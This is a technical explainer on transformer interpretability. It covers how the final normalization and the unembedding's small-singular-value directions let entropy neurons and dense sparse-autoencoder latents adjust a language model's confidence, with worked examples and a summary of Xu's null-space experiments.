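# Dense sparse-autoencoder latents, entropy regulation and the unembedding's effective null space

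## Background: the residual stream, the output layer and sparse autoencoders

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separate networks that researchers train on vectors recorded inside the model to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent represents one recognisable property of the text and is active only where that property occurs.

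Some latents, called dense latents, are active on at least a tenth of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. The model's unembedding hardly responds to the residual-stream directions with its smallest singular values, yet a substantial part of the final residual-stream vector's length lies along these directions. Many of the last layer's dense latents also point along them.

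Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, all adding to the same vector, so one would expect room in the stream to be scarce. They also found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of those dimensions, and they took the rest to be free for layers to pass information to one another. That is a good explanation in the middle of the network, but after the last layer there is no other layer to receive the information. Whatever remains in the directions that the unembedding mostly ignores may be left over, since information stays in the stream until some component deletes it, or it may affect the prediction by a route other than the unembedding matrix itself. The normalization step just before the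 unembedding offers such a route, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in several models, known as entropy neurons, that act through it.

### From the final vector to a probability

Take the last token of a prompt. Its residual stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers from a lookup table; in the 2B model, according to Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), $d$ is 2304. Each of the 26 layers then adds two vectors: the output $a^{(\ell)}$ of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output $m^{(\ell)}$ of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The final vector is the sum

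$$x = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell}\left(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right).$$

Interpretability researchers use "read" to mean only that a component multiplies the residual stream vector by a weight matrix, and "write" to mean only that it adds its output to that vector. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) starts its account of uncertainty in language models from this running sum, on the grounds that components have no other channel between layers and positions.

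The final vector does not go to the unembedding as it stands. The model first applies a final normalization, which divides the vector by a measure of its own size. GPT-2 has the older version, LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j x_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Llama 2 and Gemma 2 have RMSNorm, which uses the root mean square instead:

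$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

Here $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication, and the model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ in training. The denominator, which is $\sigma$ in LayerNorm and the root mean square in RMSNorm, is the normalization scale $s(x)$. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid division by zero.

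Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* because they suspected that LayerNorm's success comes from the division rather than the mean subtraction. Their simpler version performed about as well and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that RMSNorm has neither the mean subtraction nor the learned bias. The two denominators are related by $\mathrm{RMS}^2=\sigma^2+\mu^2$, so they are equal when the coordinates average to zero. Geometrically, the two methods differ only in how they treat the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to that direction. LayerNorm therefore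 removes anything a layer writes along it before computing the scale and the scores, whereas under RMSNorm it affects both.

Both versions of the final normalization discard the overall length of $x$ and keep only the relative sizes of its components. If every coordinate of $x$ doubles, $s(x)$ doubles too, so the normalized vector doesn't change. Before the gain is applied, this vector always has length $\sqrt d$, which is 48 for Gemma 2 2B. If $x$ grows along one direction only, its components along the other directions are therefore smaller after normalization.

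Next comes the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized vector is that token's score, its logit. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, so in the 2B model the matrix holds about 590 million numbers, more than a fifth of all parameters. The same matrix also serves as the embedding table at the input. Since the gain only multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, researchers usually fold it into the matrix beforehand. With $\tilde W_U$ for the folded matrix, the logits of a model with RMSNorm are

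$$z=\frac{\tilde W_U\,x}{s(x)}.$$

LayerNorm's mean subtraction folds into the matrix in the same way, and its bias adds a fixed offset to the logits. In this formula, a component can change $z$ either through the numerator, where its effect differs between tokens, or through the denominator, which all the logits share.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the entropy $H$ measures how widely the probability spreads:

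$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\ln|\mathcal V|$ when all $|\mathcal V|$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For Gemma 2, $\ln|\mathcal V|$ is about 12.5 nats. Higher entropy means a less confident prediction, whether or not it is correct.

Two facts about the softmax carry much of the later argument. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit changes nothing, because the factor $e^c$ cancels:

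$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_i.$$

A component can therefore raise every logit by the same large amount without affecting the prediction. This is why Stolfo and colleagues searched for neurons with little direct influence by looking at how much each neuron's effect varies across the vocabulary.

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant $a$ does change the probabilities. The ratio between two of them is $p_i/p_j=e^{z_i-z_j}$, and the multiplication turns it into $(p_i/p_j)^a$. A token that was ahead stays ahead, by a wider margin if $a$ is above 1 and by a narrower one if it is below. The entropy moves in the opposite direction to $a$, since

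$$\frac{dH}{da}=-a\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z),$$

where the variance is that of the original logits under the rescaled distribution. The right-hand side is negative unless all tokens have the same logit.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. Adding 5 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the entropy. Halving or doubling the original logits changes both but keeps the tokens in the same order. Halving lowers the top probability to 0.51 and raises the entropy to 1.02 nats, while doubling raises the top probability to 0.87 and lowers the entropy to 0.44 nats.

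Gemma 2 departs from this scheme by capping its logits before the softmax. It replaces each $z_i$ with $30\tanh(z_i/30)$, which keeps the logits between −30 and 30. The cap preserves their ranking but compresses large values more than small ones, so a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and one of 20 becomes 17.5. As a result, adding the same constant to every uncapped logit can change the output probabilities, and halving the uncapped logits does not exactly halve the capped ones. Both deviations are small for logits well inside the cap and grow near it.

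### Neurons

The MLP in each layer multiplies its (normalized) input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\mathrm{out}}\,g(W_{\mathrm{in}}x+b_{\mathrm{in}})+b_{\mathrm{out}}=\sum_i n_i\,w_{\mathrm{out}}^{(i)}+b_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

A neuron is one entry of the hidden layer between the two matrices. Its activation $n_i$ is a number that varies by token. Its output weights $w_{\mathrm{out}}^{(i)}$ are a column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, a fixed vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. The right-hand form of the equation, which Ferrando and colleagues also use, shows that a neuron always contributes the same direction, in an amount that depends on the context. Neurons in the last layer are the easiest to interpret because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after them.

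Gemma 2 applies an extra RMSNorm to the output of each MLP before adding it to the stream, so a neuron's contribution to the stream on a given token also depends on how large the combined output of the other neurons in that MLP is. GPT-2 has no such step, and its neurons write to the stream directly.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

An SAE takes a vector $x$ from the model and computes two things, a list of latent activations $f(x)$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$:

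$$f(x)=\phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Latent $i$ has an encoder vector, the $i$-th row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which determines how strongly the latent responds to $x$. It also has a decoder vector, the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that response. An SAE has many more latents than the residual stream has dimensions. For most of their work on Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 latents, or seven per dimension, from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Layers are numbered from zero, so the SAE for the last layer's output is the layer 25 SAE.

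Training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ while forcing most latents to be zero on any one token, largely through the activation function $\phi$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, and Gemma Scope uses it. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$ and leaves larger inputs unchanged. The training objective also includes a penalty on the number of active latents. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no such penalty. Under TopK, a latent can be set to zero because other latents are larger, whereas a JumpReLU latent depends only on its own input. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*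 (2025) therefore replaced TopK with JumpReLU after training, so that each latent could be computed without the others.

The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active, estimated on a large sample of text. If 64 of 16,384 latents are active on the average token, the average density is about 0.4%. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if its density is above 10%, which is about 25 times the average in this example.

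Neurons and latents each have an activation that varies with the text and a vector in the residual stream, but only neurons are part of the model. Deleting a neuron changes what the model computes. A latent belongs to a dictionary trained afterwards, and the model runs in exactly the same way without that dictionary. The latent describes what neurons and other components have already written to the residual stream. A statement such as "this latent regulates entropy" is therefore shorthand for a claim about the direction that the latent describes.

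An SAE's description of the vectors can also be poor. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's original vectors with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Accurate reconstruction would not guarantee a good description either. They note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reproduce every vector perfectly without revealing any structure.

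To find out whether a neuron or a direction matters to the output, researchers ablate it: they replace its value with a constant and run the rest of the computation again. Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron at its mean activation $\bar n_i$, which changes the final vector to

$$x' = x+(\bar n_i-n_i)\,w_{\mathrm{out}}^{(i)}.$$

The mean is a gentler choice than zero, because it removes the neuron's variation from token to token and leaves its average contribution in place. For latents, Sun and colleagues intervened on the residual stream itself. Along the latent's decoder direction they set the stream to the constant value that the decoder bias has there. If $v$ is the decoder vector scaled to length 1, the new vector is

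$$x' = x+(v\cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}}-v\cdot x)\,v.$$

Ablating a direction removes more than ablating a neuron, although the two formulas look alike. Ablating a neuron removes only the variation that neuron contributed. Ablating a direction removes all variation along it, including contributions from other neurons, attention blocks and earlier layers. It also removes part of what other latents describe if their decoder vectors are not perpendicular to $v$. A large effect from ablating a direction therefore shows that the direction matters, but not which components wrote to it.

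## The effective null space of the unembedding

A last-layer component that influences the prediction only through the normalization scale must write along directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of the unembedding ranks directions in the residual stream by how much the unembedding scales them, and the effective null space consists of the lowest-ranked ones. The number of directions to include is a choice, and it affects how accurately "null" describes them.

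### Singular values and singular directions

Let $W$ be the unembedding after two preparatory steps, folding and centring, and let $u=x/s(x)$ be the normalized residual stream. Apart from offsets that do not matter here, the logits are $Wu$. The SVD writes the matrix as

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i\,a_i\,v_i^\top.$$

The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. They are never negative, and the sum lists them from largest to smallest.

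The vectors $v_i$ are orthonormal directions in the residual stream, and the vectors $a_i$ are orthonormal with one entry per vocabulary token. Moving $u$ a distance $\varepsilon$ along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\varepsilon\sigma_i a_i$. The vector $a_i$ determines which logits rise and which fall, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ determines how much the logits move overall.

Take a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens:

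$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.01\\0&-0.02\\-1&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

A step of length 1 along the first coordinate raises the first token's logit by 1 and lowers the third token's by 1, and the singular value is $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The same step along the second coordinate changes each logit by at most 0.02, and the singular value is about 0.024. If the normalization scale is held fixed, a component could add 10 along the second coordinate and change each logit by at most 0.2, although this would lengthen the vector considerably.

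The exact null space of $W$ is the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero, which is the span of the $v_i$ whose singular values are exactly zero. GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, and a matrix with so many more rows than columns normally has only the zero vector in its null space. The effective null space is the span of the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values, for some chosen $k$. Movement within it changes the logits somewhat.

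The singular value also limits how much a step can change the log-odds between any two tokens. Since $a_i$ has length 1, two of its entries can differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $v_i$ shifts the log-odds by at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\sigma_i$. The direct effect is therefore negligible for every pair if $\sigma_i$ is close to zero, but a large effect on a few tokens is still possible if $\sigma_i is merely smaller than the other singular values.

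### Folding, centring, and left or right

The first preparatory step is to fold the learned gain $\gamma$ of the final normalization into the unembedding matrix. If the gain is almost zero at some coordinate, almost nothing a layer writes there reaches the logits, however large the raw matrix's entries are. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found such coordinates in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They give Qwen3-8B two singular values near zero and Qwen3-1.7B three. Because these near-zero values come from the gain, an analysis of the raw matrix could miss them.

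The second step centres the matrix by subtracting from each column its mean over the vocabulary. A direction that raises every logit equally has no effect on the softmax, yet it would have a large singular value in the uncentred matrix. Raising all 50,257 logits of GPT-2 Small by 0.1 changes the logit vector by a length of 22. Centring reduces this change to zero, so the singular values measure only changes in the differences between logits. The documentation of the *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, lists both steps among its weight transformations, and Stolfo and colleagues applied both. In Gemma 2, the cap on the logits makes centring slightly inexact.

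LayerNorm models have one exactly null direction, which the mean subtraction removes. Xu excludes it before decomposing the unembedding matrix, leaving 2,047 directions in Pythia-1B's 2,048-dimensional residual stream.

The vectors $v_i$ have different names in different papers. Stolfo and colleagues take them from $V$, whose columns are the right singular vectors, and Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, also uses right singular vectors in his study of the Llama 2 models. Sun and colleagues use left singular vectors for Gemma 2 2B. The name depends on how the matrix is stored. With one row per token, as above, the residual-stream directions are the right singular vectors. Transposing gives $W^\top=V\Sigma U^\top$, which makes them the left singular vectors. The two sets can be told apart by length, since in Gemma 2 2B a residual-stream direction has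 2,304 entries and a pattern over the vocabulary has 256,128. Sun and colleagues take dot products with SAE encoder vectors, which have 2,304 entries, so their left singular vectors must be residual-stream directions.

### Where the null space begins

Stolfo and colleagues sorted the 768 singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix from largest to smallest and saw a sharp drop to near zero around index 755. This drop gives a natural cutoff, and they took the last 12 directions as the effective null space. The drop surprised them because it means that training preserves a set of directions that the model could have used to distinguish tokens but doesn't.

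*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) arrives at nearly the same number while studying a different problem. Its method estimates the width of a model's residual stream from the logits alone, by counting the independent directions that a large collection of logit vectors spans. The estimates were almost exactly right for every model except GPT-2 Small, for which the method returned 757 instead of 768. At the default 16-bit precision, the model's final hidden vectors on 10,000 queries spanned only 757 directions. At 64-bit precision they spanned all 768, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the others. So GPT-2 Small has an effective null space that rounding can make exact. The method's accuracy on the other models suggests that few of them have such a large drop in singular values.

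In other models the cut is more of a convention. Cancedda's plot for Llama 2 13B shows one very large singular value, followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. He divides the directions into twenty equal bands and works with the last, and Xu does the same in other models. The cut-offs in use differ by more than a factor of ten as a share of the residual stream:

| Model | Directions analysed | Directions in the null space or bottom band | Share | Source |
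|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 12 | 1.6% | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 40 | 1.0% | Stolfo and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B | varies | bottom 1% | 1.0% | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 10 | 0.4% | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 256 | 5.0% | Cancedda |
| Pythia-1B | 2,047 | 102 | 5.0% | Xu |

(The Gemma 2B in the third row is a model of the first Gemma generation, and not the Gemma 2 2B of the fourth.)

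None of Xu's ten models has a gap in the spectrum at the edge of the 5% band. The largest singular value inside the band is within 0.3% of the next one outside it. This affects which directions fall in the band as well as how many. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate their two directions into each other, so a cut between them separates directions that are not individually stable. A cut at a wide gap, as in GPT-2 Small, doesn't have this problem.

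The choice of $k$ also affects what counts as writing into the null space. A randomly oriented vector has on average $k/d$ of its squared length in any given $k$ dimensions, so its projection there is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its length. For ten directions in Gemma 2 2B that is 6.6%, and for a 5% band it is 22%. A neuron or latent with a fifth of its length in the effective null space is therefore far above chance if that space is defined as ten directions, but close to chance if it is defined as a 5% band.

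### Dropout as a proposed cause

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that such directions go unused because of dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of a vector to zero during training. Since any coordinate of the residual stream may be lost, dropout encourages the model to store the same information in several of them. If two coordinates come to affect every logit in the same way, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves all logits unchanged, so that combination is a null direction.

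Stolfo and colleagues tested the idea on two versions of Pythia 160M, an open research model, that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The singular values were generally lower in the version with dropout, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest. This is good evidence that dropout can lower the smallest singular values, though it comes from one pair of small models. It doesn't show that dropout is necessary, and they note that entropy neurons may well exist in models trained without it.

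### Small changes to the logits, large changes to the prediction

A small singular value means that a step along the direction changes the logits little in total across the vocabulary. Xu asks whether the prediction also changes little. The example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the ___", where "cup" and "glass" may both be likely. Raising both logits equally doesn't change how likely the two words are relative to each other. A much smaller change in the difference between their logits can determine which is more likely, and nearly all of the vocabulary is irrelevant to that choice.

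Xu therefore measures each change to the final vector in two ways. If the logits move by $\delta z$ (after centring) and the prediction goes from $p$ to $p'$, the logit distance $D$ and the prediction change $K$ are

$$D=\|\delta z\|^2,\qquad K=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{p'_t}.$$

$K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For small changes it is close to $F=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta z)$, half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Xu calls $F$ the Fisher term. Written over pairs of tokens, the two measures differ only in their weights:

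$$D=\frac1{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta z_t-\delta z_{t'})^2,\qquad 2F=\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta z_t-\delta z_{t'})^2.$$

Every pair of tokens counts equally in $D$, and almost all pairs contain a token to which the model gives low probability. In $F$, a pair counts only if both tokens are probable. Suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each, and a change raises one logit by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the other by $\varepsilon$. Then $D=2\varepsilon^2$ and $F=\varepsilon^2/2$. The same change to the logits of two improbable tokens gives the same $D$, but $F$ is almost zero.

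The two measures can rank singular directions very differently. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a unit step along one direction might move every logit by 0.1, half of them up and half down, which gives a singular value of about 22. A unit step along another might raise the logit of "cup" by 1, lower that of "glass" by 1 and leave the rest unchanged, which gives a singular value of 1.4. The second direction would be near the bottom of the ordering by singular value, yet it shifts the log-odds between "cup" and "glass" by 2, while the first shifts them by at most 0.2.

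To locate such directions in real models, Xu divides the singular directions into twenty bands of equal size and computes for each band $b$ the consequence spectrum

$$C_b=\frac{\sum F_b\,/\,\sum D_b}{\sum F_{\mathrm{rand}}\,/\,\sum D_{\mathrm{rand}}},$$

where the sums run over documents and "rand" stands for changes within random subspaces with as many dimensions as the band. If $C_b$ is 1, the band's changes are exactly as consequential as random ones, relative to how far each moves the logits. Along one singular direction, $F/D$ equals $\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i)$. The singular value cancels, so a high value at the bottom of the spectrum cannot come merely from dividing by a small number. It has to come from the pattern of tokens that the direction moves.

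### What Xu found

The experiments cover ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7B and 8B versions of Qwen3. Each model read 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens and predicted the next token. Xu used 512 documents to compute an average final vector and the other 1,024 for the tests. For each test document, Xu took the final vector's component in the bottom band (the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values) and replaced it with the average vector's component. For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces of the same size, rescaling each change to match the length of the change in the bottom band. Xu kept the normalization scale at its original value throughout.

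Matching the lengths is necessary because a lot of the residual stream lies in this band. One and two layers before the end, the band accounts for 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the variance between documents. Without rescaling, the squared length of the band's changes was 2.8 to 5.6 times that of the random changes in eight of the ten models.

In every model, changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes of equal length, but they altered the prediction and raised the loss on the actual next token several times as much. This result depends more on the folding than on the centring. With folding but no centring, the logit distance was 0.10 to 0.29 times that of random changes, and the prediction change was 3.9 to 11.2 times as large. With the raw matrix, the result did not hold in the smallest model, Pythia-70M. Xu repeated the centred comparison at earlier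 token positions, on computer code and in two instruction-tuned models, and got the same result in 55 of 56 combinations.

The consequence spectrum stays within about a factor of two of random for most bands, then climbs steeply over the last few, reaching roughly 12 to 38 in the bottom band. The top band's value is only 0.4 to 2.4, but removing its component still raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band's in nine of the ten models, because changes in the top band move the logits so much. The smallest singular directions therefore affect the loss out of proportion to how far they move the logits, but these results don't show that they affect it most.

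The results also vary widely between documents. Per unit of logit distance, the bottom band changed the prediction more than the random changes did in 83 to 93% of documents, depending on the model. Its total prediction change was larger in only 47 to 68%, because the band moves the logits much less. In the median document, replacing the band's component raised the loss about as much as a random change of the same length. The 10% of documents with the largest excess over random accounted for 63 to 115% of the total excess, where a figure above 100% means that the remaining documents together were below random.

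Xu explains this by the difference between the unembedding vectors of the model's two most probable tokens, $w_1-w_2$. A random direction would have 5% of its squared length in the bottom band. The share for $w_1-w_2$ is several times that, while the share for two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary is below 5%. Token frequency accounts for much of this gap. Pairs drawn according to the model's average probabilities have 7.2 to 10.8 times the uniform pairs' share, and the share for the two most probable tokens is 29 to 59% higher still. The loss excess appears only among documents where the share for $w_1-w_2$ is above 5%, as one would expect if the band's changes act by disturbing that difference.

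Two further tests support the explanation. Xu raised the softmax temperature, which divides all logits by a constant and spreads the probability over more tokens. At a temperature of 8, the band changed the prediction only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much as random changes did, in line with its small logit distance. Xu also replaced a document's bottom-band component with that of a second document, whose most probable token was the first document's second most probable. In nine models, the replacement closed a median of 15 to 54% of the gap in log-odds between the two documents, beyond what random replacements achieved. In the tenth, Qwen3-8B, the effect was not clearly different from zero. The replacement showed no such effect when the second document was chosen at random, but a random document gives the first document's candidate tokens almost no probability, so there was little effect to detect.

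Xu points to a possible origin in theoretical work on simplified models, where the output weights that rule out implausible tokens keep growing during training while those that set the odds among plausible tokens stay finite. If this carries over to real models, the distinctions between plausible tokens would end up at the bottom of the spectrum. The evidence so far supports only that half of the account, since Xu did not establish that the top directions rule out implausible tokens. More generally, *Small Singular Values Matter* finds departures from random-matrix behaviour among the smallest singular values of transformer weight matrices, which suggests that training shapes that end of the spectrum too.

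### How much of the null-space picture survives

Xu's band is much wider than the effective null spaces used in the work on entropy neurons and dense latents. A 5% band in Gemma 2 2B would contain 115 directions, whereas Sun and colleagues use ten. Most of a band that wide is not close to null. The root mean square of its singular values is 56 to 64% of the root mean square over all directions. A large effect on the prediction is therefore not very surprising, and it is little evidence about the ten or twelve directions with the smallest singular values.

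The Qwen models give more direct evidence about the directions with the smallest singular values. Their two or three near-zero directions account for 43% of the squared length of the band's change in Qwen3-8B and 38% in Qwen3-1.7B. When Xu excluded them and matched the random changes to the shorter remaining length, the prediction change rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that of the random changes in the larger model and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in the smaller. The excluded directions had therefore added much of the length but almost no direct effect, as the null-space picture predicts. The limit $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\sigma_i$ guarantees this for singular values close enough to zero. The dozen directions beyond GPT-2 Small's sharp drop probably behave the same way. Xu did not test any Gemma model, so the effect of the ten directions in Gemma 2 2B still needs to be measured.

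Outside such near-zero directions, a small singular value is weak evidence of a small direct effect, because it counts every token equally. Stolfo and colleagues searched for entropy neurons by looking for low variance in a neuron's effect across the vocabulary, which has the same weakness. A neuron could have low variance and still change which of two likely tokens gets the higher probability. They also measured the effect on the loss with the normalization scale held fixed, which excludes this possibility.

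Some earlier results seem to conflict with Xu's. Hu and colleagues, who developed the hallucination detection method HARP, reported that removing the bottom 5% of directions at the final layer does not change the ranking of the top tokens. Joshi and colleagues found that a similar removal left task accuracy largely unchanged. When Xu repeated the HARP removal on web text in Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable token stayed the same in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. HARP's evaluation used different prompts and scoring, which may explain part of the disagreement. Task accuracy can also stay the same while the underlying probabilities change.

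Low-rank compression saves memory by dropping the directions with the smallest singular values. When Xu removed 20% of the unembedding's directions this way, without retraining, the loss rose by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than when the removed directions were random. Removing the singular directions with the smallest expected effect on the prediction instead raised the loss less than random removal did.

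These results are not evidence against the route through the normalization scale, because Xu held the scale fixed and so measured only the direct route from the vector through the unembedding. Xu also replaced the whole component in the band, whereas an entropy neuron contributes only part of it. When the model recomputed the scale after each change, the band's prediction change relative to random was 1.00 to 1.21 times its fixed-scale value. The same set of directions can therefore act through both routes. If ablating a latent's direction changes the entropy, the direction's alignment with small singular values does not show which route caused the change. Determining that requires repeating the ablation with the scale held fixed.

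## How entropy neurons change confidence through the final normalization

A last-layer neuron that writes only into the unembedding's effective null space can still change the prediction. If it lengthens the final vector, the final normalization shrinks every logit by the same factor, and the model becomes less confident. Entropy neurons act mainly this way.

### From a longer vector to a flatter distribution

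Split the final vector $x$ into a visible part $x_v$ of length $r$ and a perpendicular part of length $n$ in the effective null space. Assume for now that the unembedding maps the null-space part exactly to zero. Under RMSNorm the normalization scale is the vector's length divided by $\sqrt d$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length, so

$$z=\frac{\tilde W_U\,x_v}{s(x)}=\frac{\sqrt d\;\tilde W_U\,x_v}{\sqrt{r^2+n^2}}.$$

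Without the null-space part, the denominator would be $r$. Adding it multiplies every logit by

$$a=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+n^2}},$$

which is below 1 whenever $n$ is not zero. The same formula holds for LayerNorm once the mean has gone, apart from a bias term discussed below. In effect, the null-space part sets a softmax temperature of $T=1/a=\sqrt{1+n^2/r^2}$. Unlike a temperature that a user sets, it can differ from one token to the next.

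For example, if the visible part of the vector has length 10 and three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.44 nats. A neuron then adds a component of length 7.5 in the null space, which raises the vector's length to $\sqrt{100+56.25}=12.5$. After normalization, the logits are $10/12.5=0.8$ times their earlier values, or 3.2, 1.6 and 0. This has the same effect as a temperature of 1.25, raising the entropy to 0.58 nats without changing the order of the tokens.

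When $n$ is much smaller than $r$, the factor is about $1-n^2/2r^2$, so a null-space component one tenth as long as the visible part shrinks the logits by only half a percent. If the residual stream starts with no null-space component, a neuron therefore has to write a long vector to have a noticeable effect.

### When the direction already holds something

The null space is rarely empty. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a substantial part of the final vector's length lies there. Suppose that the stream already has a component $c$ along a null direction and a neuron adds $m$ along the same direction, where both numbers can be negative. The logits change by the factor

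$$a=\sqrt{\frac{r^2+c^2}{r^2+(c+m)^2}}.$$

If $m$ has the same sign as $c$, the vector grows and the entropy rises. If $m$ has the opposite sign, it cancels some or all of $c$, so the vector shrinks and the entropy falls, unless $m$ is more than twice the size of $c$. In that case the vector ends up longer than it started, and the entropy rises. The table continues the example, starting from a component of 7.5.

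| Addition $m$ | Component afterwards | Length of the vector | Logits | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.5 | 12.5 | 3.2, 1.6, 0 | 0.58 |
| +7.5 | 15 | 18.0 | 2.2, 1.1, 0 | 0.79 |
| −7.5 | 0 | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.44 |
| −15 | −7.5 | 12.5 | 3.2, 1.6, 0 | 0.58 |
| −20 | −12.5 | 16.0 | 2.5, 1.2, 0 | 0.73 |

Whether a neuron raises or lowers entropy therefore depends on what other components have already written, as well as on its own output weights. With several null directions, $c$ and $m$ are vectors, and the scale grows when $2\,c\cdot m+\|m\|^2$ is positive.

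An existing null-space component also makes the scale much more sensitive to further additions. In the example, adding 1 to an empty null direction lengthens the vector from 10 to 10.05, or by 0.5%, while adding 1 to a component of 7.5 lengthens it from 12.5 to 13.1, or by 5%. A model that keeps a large component in the null space can therefore adjust its confidence with fairly small additions.

In LayerNorm models the ranking of the tokens is not quite safe from all this. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes out the logit of token $t$ as

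$$z_t=\frac{u_t\cdot x}{s(x)}+w_t\cdot\beta,$$

where $w_t$ is the token's row of the original unembedding, $u_t$ is the folded row, and $\beta$ is LayerNorm's bias. The scale divides only the first term. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) separates the same two terms for GPT-2 and uses the bias term as a statistic related to how likely the model is to generate each token. As the scale grows, the logits approach these fixed offsets instead of zero, and the prediction approaches a fixed default distribution instead of a uniform one. Two nearly tied tokens can change places on the way. If their first terms are 2.0 and 1.5 and their offsets are 0 and 0.45, the logits are 2.0 and 1.95. A factor of 0.8 turns them into 1.6 and 1.65. RMSNorm has no bias, so the ranking stays exactly the same.

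### How researchers found the neurons

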